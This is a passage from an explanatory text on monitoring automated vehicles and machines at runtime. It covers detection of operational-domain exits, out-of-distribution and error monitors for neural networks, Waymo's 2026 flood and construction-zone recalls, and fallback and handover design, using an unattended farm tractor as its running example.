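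Weather data from outside the machine don't depend on its sensors. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions and adjusts its operations to them (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). But such data may come too late or cover too wide an area. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that one of its empty cars got stuck in floodwater in the city on 20 May 2026 before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Farms have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a weather station ten kilometres away can measure the wind but not the dust behind the tractor.

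Consistency checks use information the machine already has. If a radar on the tractor detects a fence post at 35 m and the camera doesn't, the camera's useful range is probably less than 35 m, even if the visibility estimate is higher. This works only when there is something to detect. A recent event can also serve as a check. On the day of the Atlanta flood, a passenger told WSB-TV that her Waymo got out of one pool of water, then drove into another a few minutes later without slowing as much as she expected. The first pool was good evidence that the streets ahead might be flooded.

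Position also needs such checks, since the tractor's ODD allows an error of at most 5 cm. RNTF's *ESA study* (2026), an article from a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports that a European Space Agency study of automated driving named availability, robustness and verification as priorities, rather than accuracy alone. A receiver that is usually accurate to a centimetre is of little use to a monitor if it does not indicate when its position is wrong.

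### Signs in the work itself

The tractor can also monitor how well the job is going, for example by measuring wheel slip. If the wheels turn fast enough for 6 km/h but the tractor moves at only 4.8 km/h, the slip is 20%, and wet soil is a likely reason. This check needs only the wheel speed and a separate measure of ground speed, not a camera or a moisture sensor.

The monitor could also measure the force needed to pull the tool, which a blockage would raise. A patch of heavy clay also raises the force, so a fixed limit would stop the tractor at every patch. The monitor could instead compare the force with that measured on the previous pass, a few metres away. If clay is the cause, the force should have risen at about the same place on that pass and should fall once the tractor leaves the patch, whereas a blockage moves with the tractor and keeps the force high.

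These signs appear only after conditions have begun to affect the work. That is acceptable for a blockage, because a tractor that stops after 20 m instead of continuing all night saves nearly all the ground. It is too late if the tractor is sliding down a wet slope or has failed to detect a person.

Makers can account for performance earlier by measuring it in testing. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun's University of Waterloo dissertation, proposes using failure probabilities from tests before deployment to improve warnings on the road. Suppose tests found that the tractor's cameras miss a standing person in 1% of images in clear air and 20% in thick dust. If the monitor estimates a 30% chance of thick dust, the chance of a miss is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%. The makers could set a limit on that figure, which is more relevant to safety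 than a distance in metres.

But a farmer can't check a limit of that kind by looking out of the window. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns from data the conditions in which an object detector works reliably. The method expresses these conditions both as a monitor and as an ODD meant to be understandable to people.

### Shrinking the domain when a part fails

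A monitor also has to handle faults in the vehicle itself. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), another Waterloo thesis, proposes that an automated vehicle keep a working copy of its ODD and change it to match what the vehicle can still do. The aim is to keep as much function as possible after a failure instead of stopping the vehicle every time. Colwell built a proof of concept for the university's research vehicle and called the results promising.

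If the tractor's soil moisture sensor fails, the tractor can no longer determine whether the 8° limit or the 4° limit applies, so the monitor restricts the ODD to slopes of up to 4° on any soil. Based on the earlier figures for slope and wetness, this cuts the permitted share of the farmer's hours from 87.5% to 50%. Stopping the tractor until someone replaces the sensor would reduce that share to zero.

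If the sensor fails while the tractor is on a dry 6° slope, the tractor is outside its restricted ODD even though the ground and weather have not changed. It needs a way to leave the slope without exceeding the new limit for long.

All this requires the tractor to detect that the sensor has failed. That is easy when the sensor sends no signal, but a sensor stuck reporting dry soil all night appears to work, and the monitor would keep permitting 8° in the rain. Checking the reading against a rain gauge or wheel slip could reveal the fault.

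### Counting the exits a monitor misses

A maker who claims that the tractor stops in thick dust should be able to produce evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such evidence might fit into a safety argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its example is a driverless truck that runs between logistics hubs, with an ODD that includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

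Loba and colleagues set out to show that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. They divide this into three claims: the truck correctly determines the conditions, including road type and snowfall; it recognises when those conditions amount to an exit; and recognising an exit triggers the manoeuvre that brings the truck to a safe state. They added the third claim while adapting a general template to the truck, and say that a template without it would be flawed. The Waymo case in San Antonio is a good reason to include it, because the car detected the flood and still drove on.

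One proposal for keeping the snowfall claim under review after the trucks enter service is to track the false negative rate, the share of heavy snowfalls that the truck fails to detect. If the rate exceeds its threshold, the maker investigates the cause. It might then narrow the ODD, change the sensors, or decide that the threshold was wrong. The last option is reasonable early on, when the first threshold is partly a guess, but a company under pressure to keep its trucks moving could abuse it.

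Loba and colleagues offer this rate as an example and report no measurements. To measure it, someone would have to compare the truck's log with roadside weather stations or go through the recorded video, because a missed exit leaves no entry in the log. To be 95% confident that the truck misses fewer than 5% of heavy snowfalls, the maker needs about 59 of them in a row without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a rate below 1%, it needs 299. A route with ten heavy snowfalls a winter would take six winters to provide 59. More trucks on more routes would speed this up, but trucks in the same storm don't count as separate tests.

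The aircraft study by Christensen and colleagues provides measured figures for the comparison step alone. Used as monitors, the ODDs they derived would have missed at most about 2% of the states outside the permitted set, but would also have falsely signalled an exit in roughly half of the permitted states. Sensor errors would increase both figures.

### On the map but outside the domain

Position is the easiest condition to monitor, since a car can compare its location with a map. But the map shows only what its makers recorded. According to the report Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

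A check of position against the service area would have found every one of these cars inside it. ISO's scheme has entries for temporary changes like these, including mobile work zones and temporary structures, but it also says that a zone in the ODD includes everything within it unless the ODD explicitly excludes something. An ODD that listed the freeways of Phoenix and didn't mention roadworks would therefore have included the closed ramps. The farmer has the same problem if a contractor digs a drainage trench across a field after the tractor has mapped it.

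The Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy uses both advance information and the car's own detection. According to its amended report to NHTSA, the company made operational changes to identify planned construction zones. It also updated the software to recognise zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

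Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven did so after 1 October, including three on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

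The eleven entries can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the reports omit how many closures the cars detected and avoided in the same weeks. They do show that neither the update nor the narrower conditions had solved the problem. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development. By then it had stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, as The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That restriction rules out many open roads, but a car can check it from the map instead of having to recognise a row of cones at 65 mph.

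## Detecting inputs that a learned model was not prepared for

Suppose a calf gets through the fence and lies down in the stubble at noon. Every condition in the tractor's operational design domain (ODD) still holds, so even a perfect ODD monitor would report no exit. But the neural network that processes the camera images has only three labels, "person", "fence post" and "open ground", and its training images contained no calves. It has to choose one of the three, and it may label the calf "open ground" with 97% confidence.

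*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes inputs that are far from anything in the training data but that the network still classifies with high probability. The maker can add calves to the ODD, but the next unfamiliar object may be a roll of fencing wire. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, without needing a list of them.

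Limits on measured conditions can also miss failures that occur in ordinary conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a monitor for a self-parking car. If the car fails in a simulated run even though conditions were within the original limits, they use that run to learn tighter limits. One learned rule, for low sun angles, excluded vehicle lighting above about 60 lux. Few engineers would have written that rule in advance, and it may reflect a quirk of the simulation.

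### Three things a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of monitor by what they try to establish:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its makers specified.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input is unlike the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor, or error monitor for short, checks for signs that the network's output is wrong.

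The calf is inside the ODD, but it differs from the training data and is labelled wrongly. These three properties don't always occur together. The tractor's software mistakes the grey fence post for a shadow on a clear day, even though the post is inside the ODD and looks like hundreds of posts in the training pictures. The network may still recognise someone in a bright orange cape as a person, even if nobody in the training pictures looks similar.

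An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs. It would stop a tractor for an unfamiliar sight such as a cape, but let it hit a post that the model missed in a familiar scene. The operator cares most about wrong outputs, which are also the hardest to detect because the tractor has no correct answer to compare them with while it works.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

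The oldest of the common methods uses the network's own confidence. A classifier usually produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose the calf gets 6 for open ground, 2 for post and 1 for person. The softmax function turns these scores, z₁ to z_K, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Given an image of a calf, a classifier assigns open ground a probability of 97.6%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017 that a monitor take the classifier's highest class probability and reject the input if it falls below a threshold. Developers might choose the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. If that threshold were 80%, the image of the calf would pass too.

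Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the logits. If the network found little evidence for any class and gave the calf logits of −4, −8 and −9, the confidence would still be 97.6%. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method, the energy score, which avoids this by taking the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator. The energy score is about 6.0 for the first set of logits and −4.0 for the second, so a threshold between them would flag the second. It would not help if the network found strong evidence for the wrong class.

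A second family of methods measures distance. Before it produces logits, the network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Images of posts tend to have similar features, which form a cloud of points around an average. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features, x, are from that average, μ, relative to how much the cloud spreads in each direction:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

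Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the features. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point 3 units from the average along the first feature has a distance of 3, while a point 3 units from the average along the second has a distance of 1. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary images have a distance below 2.45, so a monitor with that threshold would flag the first point and accept the second. With several classes, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest class's cloud of points.

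This method can detect a confidently misclassified calf if the calf's features differ from those of open ground. But a network that learned to separate people and posts from ground by their upright shape may have no feature that distinguishes a low brown animal from low brown stubble.

Makers can also train several networks, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 95%, 90%, 20%, 60% and 10% that an image shows a person. The average is 55%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If all five had given 55%, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. Agreement at 55% suggests an image that is ambiguous in a familiar way, such as a distant shape that could be a person or a post. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image, so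 each network extrapolates differently. The monitor flags an image when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold, which the makers can again set using ordinary test images.

Five networks need roughly five times as much computing as one. They also share their training data, so they may all make the same mistake. If no training picture contained a calf, all five could classify a calf as open ground.

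### Reading the test figures

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 100%.

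AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less useful to someone running a machine. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is closer to what an operator needs. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs it also flags. Some papers reverse the roles, setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and measuring the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepts, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

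The table shows how the two figures compare if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Gap between the groups' average scores (standard deviations) | AUROC | Familiar inputs flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1% |

This detector has an AUROC of 92% but would flag more than a third of ordinary images. Even at a false-alarm rate of 9%, most alarms may be false, because inputs the model was not prepared for are rare.

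Both figures also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. Testers often take a network trained on one set of pictures, such as animals and vehicles, and show it another set, such as house numbers, as Guérin and colleagues do in some of their tests. A high score on that test is weak evidence that the method would flag calves in stubble, which look much more like the training pictures.

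### Three monitors on an approach to landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares all three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The researchers made 12,212 synthetic images with Google Earth Studio and kept the roughly 64% that fell inside the ODD, a cone-shaped region of positions and angles from which an aircraft would normally approach. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used images of five other runways to check it during development.

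The operational design domain (ODD) monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the limits of the cone. The ODD also required clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor could not check these conditions because the records contained no weather data.

The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. It flagged an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. For the error monitor, the researchers recorded the features that the network produced when it found training runways correctly, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. The monitor flagged a new detection as suspect if its features fell outside every box.

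They tested the system on 2,212 new synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew its outline too inaccurately, and on this strict standard the network was wrong on 20.2% of images. The study reports results as shares of all images. Converted into shares of the wrong and right outputs, they are:

| Monitors | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
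|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| Error | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the three together caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. The table supports that, but also shows that the monitors were weak. Together they caught 48% of the errors while rejecting 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the error monitor did much better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that so many false rejections make the monitors unfit for safety-critical use. They chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle, and a more elaborate one might do better.

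The OOD monitor was far more useful when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or brightness to the images at three levels of severity. They left the position records unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught every error, while the error monitor caught only 6% of them. This may be because the error monitor relies on features from a network that the noise has already disrupted.

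The three answers differ at the lightest noise level. When an aircraft is inside the landing cone and its camera adds a little noise to the image, the ODD monitor accepts the position, the OOD monitor flags the image as unlike the training data, and the network is still right about two times in three. The OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of images at this level, including virtually every one that the network had processed correctly. An aircraft with such a monitor would in effect have no camera guidance, although most of the guidance would have been good.

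Medium "frosted" blur produced the opposite result. The network's error rate nearly doubled, to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected about the same share of images as without blur, 19%. This kind of blur apparently changes the four measured properties too little to raise the rejection rate. Like an ODD, an OOD detector therefore has a list of what it measures, but its list contains properties of the image instead of the weather.

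### Unusual and wrong are different things

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should aim to stop wrong outputs rather than detect out-of-distribution inputs, because an input's resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to whether the model's output will be wrong.

"Out of distribution" is hard to define. One network classified small pictures with 93.7% accuracy, but as the pictures were made brighter in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the pictures became out of distribution. If a monitor rejects them at the first step, it discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it waits until the second step, it lets through the first-step answers, nearly a fifth of which are wrong.

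To test the objection, they simulated a detector that makes no mistakes about what is in or out of distribution. They could do this because they knew which dataset each test picture came from. They then measured the share of the network's errors that the detector would catch, across 27 test sets and two kinds of network. When the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new classes, the median share was below 93%. The remaining errors were on pictures from the familiar set, which the detector correctly accepted. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

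Even perfect OOD detection would not close this gap. Guérin and colleagues also found that the best monitor for spotting unfamiliar pictures was not always the best for spotting errors, so a buyer who compared products by their OOD scores could pick the wrong one. They propose testing monitors directly on whether they reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard and notes that a trained network often gets some of its own training pictures wrong.

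Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept the goal of finding unfamiliar inputs but argue that the usual methods measure something else. Some methods flag an input as unfamiliar when the network's output is uncertain, and others when the input's features are far from those of the training data. The network may be uncertain about the distant shape that could be a person or a post, even though the shape is familiar. It may also be certain about the calf, which is unfamiliar, and the calf's features may lie close to those of stubble. According to Li and colleagues, larger models, more data and training on outliers don't remove the mismatch. They also find fundamental limitations in methods that model the distribution of inputs directly.

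The two objections partly offset each other. Flagging the ambiguous shape is a mistake if the monitor is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, but sensible if it is meant to find likely errors, because the network may well be wrong about whether the shape is a person. Li and colleagues' criticism is therefore weaker against a monitor that its makers use and test as an error monitor, although the calf remains a problem under either aim.

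The landing study, which Guérin co-wrote, is a partial reply to Guérin and colleagues. It keeps OOD monitoring but restricts it to the input itself, and classifies methods based on the network's features or outputs as error monitoring. It recommends filtering out obviously unusual images first, then using the error monitor for subtler cases. The results with strong noise support this order.

An OOD monitor is also worth keeping because it might react to conditions that nobody has recorded, even if it can't determine whether they matter. Makers can't test an error monitor on those conditions because the test requires correctly labeled pictures of them.

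### What normal data cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a theoretical result they first published in 2022. They ask when any algorithm could learn OOD detection, meaning that its error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows. Their negative results depend on the assumption that the algorithm learns only from familiar data but has to work for any unfamiliar data. The tractor's maker is in the same position, with thousands of pictures of ordinary stubble but none of the unexpected things the tractor may encounter.

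The clearest difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so the same picture could come from either group. Suppose a slight brown haze appears in 10% of familiar pictures, because the tractor raises some dust, and in 50% of unfamiliar ones, which come from dust storms. If 10 pictures in 1,000 come from storms, accepting hazy pictures lets through 5 storm pictures, while rejecting them discards 99 familiar ones, so accepting makes fewer errors. If 500 in 1,000 come from storms, accepting lets through 250 storm pictures and rejecting discards only 50 familiar ones, so rejecting makes fewer errors.

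The right answer is different in the two cases, but the training pictures are identical because they include no storms and contain no information about how common storms will be. No learning method can choose correctly in both cases, even with more pictures of ordinary stubble.

Fang and colleagues prove that many kinds of model cannot, in general, learn out-of-distribution detection, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Roughly, a model of limited flexibility can't draw a boundary that fits tightly enough around the familiar data to exclude every possible kind of unfamiliar input. For one standard type of neural network, they show that learning is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result gives a maker little reassurance.

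These results rule out a method that works for all unfamiliar data, but Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection can be learned. It can be learned, for example, when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style from the training images, which helps explain why detectors do well when testers show them house numbers. Conditions may also be favourable for a machine that must recognise a few known kinds of surprise in a fixed setting. They probably aren't for the tractor in open country, because the surprises there can look much like stubble.

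*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) argues that this standard is too strict because it requires a single amount of training data to be enough for every case. Several of the negative results become positive under a looser standard that lets the amount depend on the case. That is encouraging as theory, but a maker who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect still couldn't tell how much data would be enough.

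### Monitoring the whole driving system

A vehicle can crash even when its network classifies every object correctly, for example because its planned path is based on the assumption that a car in the next lane will stay there. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) therefore monitor a complete driving system in *EvoEye*. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator and collected data from the parts that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. A small neural network uses the latest five readings, which span about a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Each estimate takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

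This is an error monitor for the whole car. Unlike an OOD detector, it learns from examples of failure, which Cheng and colleagues could obtain because the crashes were simulated. They tested it on a highway where other cars cut in and at an intersection where the car makes an unprotected turn. They set the threshold to give false alarms on about 5% of safe moments in a separate validation set.

| Monitor | Dangerous moments caught, highway | Dangerous moments caught, intersection | AUROC, highway | AUROC, intersection |
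|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 0% | 35.0% | 55.8% | 85.7% |
| Anomaly detector | 11.1% | 23.4% | 57.9% | 71.4% |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9% | 64.8% | 77.4% | 91.8% |
| EvoEye, after further training | 56.4% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 94.3% |

The anomaly detector is the closest of these to OOD detection. It used the same signals from inside Apollo but learned only from moments without a collision, and it flagged moments it couldn't reconstruct well. Its poor results fit Guérin and colleagues' argument that unusual moments and dangerous ones are different, although a better anomaly detector might narrow the gap.

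The researchers spent six hours of simulation searching for situations in which the monitor had performed badly, then retrained it on them. This worked better than using the same time on random situations or on a search for crashes. The retrained monitor detected 31% of the dangerous moments that the first version had missed on the highway, and 48% of those it had missed at the intersection. A farm machinery maker could use the same approach if somebody could build a realistic simulation of stones, soil and stubble.

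Counted by whole runs, the first version warned of nearly every collision but also raised alarms in most safe runs. On the highway, it raised an alarm before all 25 collisions in the test, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds, but also in 42 of the 50 runs that ended safely, so its precision was only 37.3%. At the intersection, it raised an alarm before 98 of the 99 collisions, with a median warning of 2.8 seconds, but also in 26 of the 33 safe runs.

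Cheng and colleagues point out that scattered false alarms inflate the older monitors' scores when whole runs are counted, because any alarm in a run that ends in a crash counts as a success. The same seems partly true of their own monitor. On the highway, its median warning came more than a second before the three-second window that the researchers labeled as dangerous. Some of those early alarms may have correctly anticipated danger, but others were probably luck.

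The test covered one driving system and two simulated situations, which the researchers chose because they are dangerous. Neither situation involved glare, floodwater or a closed lane.

### What an operator can infer from silence

A farmer asleep in bed has only the monitor's silence to go on. What it tells him depends on two rates, the share of errors that the monitor catches and the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags:

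odds of an error after silence = odds before × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of correct outputs flagged)

Suppose the tractor's network is wrong on one image in 1,000. If the monitor flags 90% of errors and 5% of correct outputs, an unflagged output has about a one in 9,500 chance of being wrong. If it flags 20% of errors and 19% of correct outputs, as the OOD monitor in the landing study did on undamaged images, that chance is about one in 1,010, almost the same as without a monitor.

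In the landing system, the network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, 19.9% of those the OOD monitor accepted, and 17.7% of those all three monitors accepted. The ODD and error monitors alone rejected far fewer images than all three together, and the network was wrong on 17.6% of the images they accepted. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong slightly more often on images the OOD monitor accepted (40.6%) than on all images (38.6%).

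When a monitor raises many alarms, its silence can be a more reliable sign of safety, but it is silent less often. EvoEye stayed silent in only 8 of the 132 test runs at the intersection, and one of those 8 ended in a collision. The collision rate across all runs was much higher, at 75%, but an operator could hardly rely on EvoEye's silence to leave a car unsupervised.

The rates also apply only to errors like those in the test. If nobody tested the tractor's monitor on animals, its overall catch rate is a very poor guide to how it will handle the calf. A maker who reports a catch rate should say which kinds of error it covers, so that the farmer with cattle next door knows to check the fence.

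An OOD detector can also flag only what the monitored sensor can pick up. A detector on the tractor's forward camera correctly raises no alarm when the tool is blocked, because nothing in the images is unusual.

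## What the machine does after leaving its domain

Suppose the tractor is on a 6° slope at four in the afternoon when it starts to rain. The soil sensor registers wet ground, and the monitor correctly detects a domain exit, because the tractor's ODD allows only 4° on wet soil. The tractor is still on the slope, and the farmer is at a cattle market 40 minutes away.

The fallback is whatever the tractor or a person does next. Its goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop in a safe place. SAE International's definition for road vehicles requires a stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the machine can reach from where it is, which may still be high. For example, a tractor on a wet slope would be safer parked on level ground at the edge of the field, but it may have no safe way to get there.

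### Five possible responses

| Response | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Carry on more slowly or with fewer functions | The remaining functions are good enough for the present conditions, and the machine can check that they are |
| Hand over to a person at the controls | The person is there, awake, and has time to understand the situation |
| Ask a remote helper | The data link works, a helper is free, the cameras show what matters, and the machine can safely wait |
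| Stop in place | Nothing is likely to hit the machine, nobody needs it to move, and the spot won't become more dangerous |
| Move to a safer place and stop | The machine can still steer, brake and see where it is going, knows of a suitable place, and does no harm by moving |

Slowing down may be enough for the tractor. Its makers set the slope limits so that it could brake from 20 km/h within 8 m. On a wet 6° slope, with the grip assumed earlier, it needs about 9 m to stop from 20 km/h but only 3.3 m from 12 km/h. The makers could let it finish the pass at 12 km/h and drive down to level ground. If they also set the limits because wheels ruin wet soil, slowing down isn't enough, and the tractor should leave by the shortest route with its tool raised.

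Designers have to choose among these responses before they choose the hardware, because carrying on requires more working parts than stopping does. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* models this choice for driverless cars, treating a car's capability after a fault as that of the weakest layer the task needs, such as sensing, computing or braking. If a fault leaves sensing at 80% of normal and braking at 40%, the car's capability is 40%. It can then stop if stopping requires 30%, but it can't carry on if carrying on requires 70%.

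The model also checks each direction separately. A car that has lost its right rear sensor may see well enough overall but not in the direction it has to move to reach the kerb. The paper tests the method only on an invented vehicle, so the percentages a real car would need are still an open question.

### Where a stop is safe

A tractor that stops in an empty field blocks nobody, and if it sits there for hours, the loss is mostly time. Stopping can be dangerous in a gateway that opens onto a road, or on dry stubble that a hot exhaust could set alight, but manufacturers can list most such exceptions in advance.

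A car that stops in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. At 65 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 44 m before braking and another 60 m before stopping. If a bend or spray hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, an alert driver will still hit it at about 40 mph. The automated car therefore has to get out of the lane, which requires much of the sensing and steering that the fault or the weather may have impaired.

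An aircraft can't stop in the air. Its minimal risk condition is on the ground, perhaps half an hour away, so it has to keep flying in a degraded state until it lands. Garmin's Autoland, fitted to some small aircraft in case the pilot is incapacitated, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engine. An autopilot that only disconnects hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. When the autopilot disconnected on Comair Flight 3272, the pilots had to take over an aircraft that was already rolling and close to a stall.

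### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a handover second by second. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The driver can look away from the road but has to stay belted in the seat, ready to respond to a "transition demand", the system's request to take over.

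The table assumes that the car holds 130 km/h for the first ten seconds, the driver never responds, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for.

| Time since the demand began | What the system does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration; suspends films and other distractions on the car's own screens | 0 m |
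| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The driver can end the sequence by holding the wheel, provided the system confirms that he is attentive, for example by detecting that he is looking at the road. If he doesn't take over, the car stops and remains stopped until someone moves it manually. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

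For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m of warning on these assumptions. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or roadworks, the demand comes when the system detects it. The system must then keep driving for at least ten seconds in conditions it has just classified as unsuitable. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it.

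A maker therefore has to set the declared limit some way short of what the system can handle. If fog cuts the distance at which the system can detect a stationary car to 80 m, the system has to slow to about 90 km/h to stop within that distance at 4 m/s², even if it brakes without delay. A system that declared its exit only when it could no longer detect what was ahead could not drive safely for the ten seconds.

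The car also needs somewhere to stop. The United Nations rules call for the stopping area that minimises risk in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, the car's own lane. They allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. If the car detects nothing behind it, it has to assume a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, that vehicle might be doing 160 km/h in an ordinary lane but no more than 80 km/h on the hard shoulder.

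The gap needed behind the car, *S*, follows from those assumptions:

S = 0.4Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5v

Here *v* is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going, both in metres per second. The other driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds, at 3.7 m/s², and must end up no closer to the car than the distance it covers in half a second. If the car has slowed to 60 km/h, it needs about 124 m of clear view to enter a slower ordinary lane and about 15 m to enter the hard shoulder. A car with a dirty rear sensor might see only far enough to enter the hard shoulder.

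None of this would let a driver sleep, because the system counts him as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns him, and within another 15 seconds it has to issue a transition demand.

### A call the farmer can use

A lane-keeping car alerts the driver first and stops only if the driver doesn't respond. An unattended tractor should put itself in a state in which it can wait before it calls the farmer, because the farmer may take an hour to arrive and may never receive the call.

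How long it has to be able to wait is a simple sum:

waiting time ≥ time to notice the call + time to decide + time to arrive

If the farmer takes 10 minutes to notice his phone at the market, 5 to decide and 40 to drive back, the tractor has to stay safe for 55 minutes. It could wait on level ground until the next day, but within 20 minutes the rain might make the soil on the slope too soft to drive on, so the tractor has to leave the slope before anyone answers.

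The message should save the operator time. If he is at the market and receives only "Tractor stopped", he may drive home to find that the shower has passed. A more useful message gives the place, the reading and the limit it crossed, what the tractor has already done, what it can still do, and how long it can wait. In this case, he might learn that the soil turned wet on a 6° slope, that the tractor is parked at the bottom with the tool raised, and that the level half of the field is still within limits. He could then approve work on that half and stay at the market. A picture would help with a blocked tool, but only if a camera points at it.

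The system also needs a plan for when the farmer doesn't answer the message, such as calling a neighbour. If the tractor has no signal, the farmer's phone can still raise an alarm when the tractor misses its regular check-ins. With a check-in every five minutes and an alarm after three misses, he would learn within about 15 minutes that something was wrong, though not what it was.

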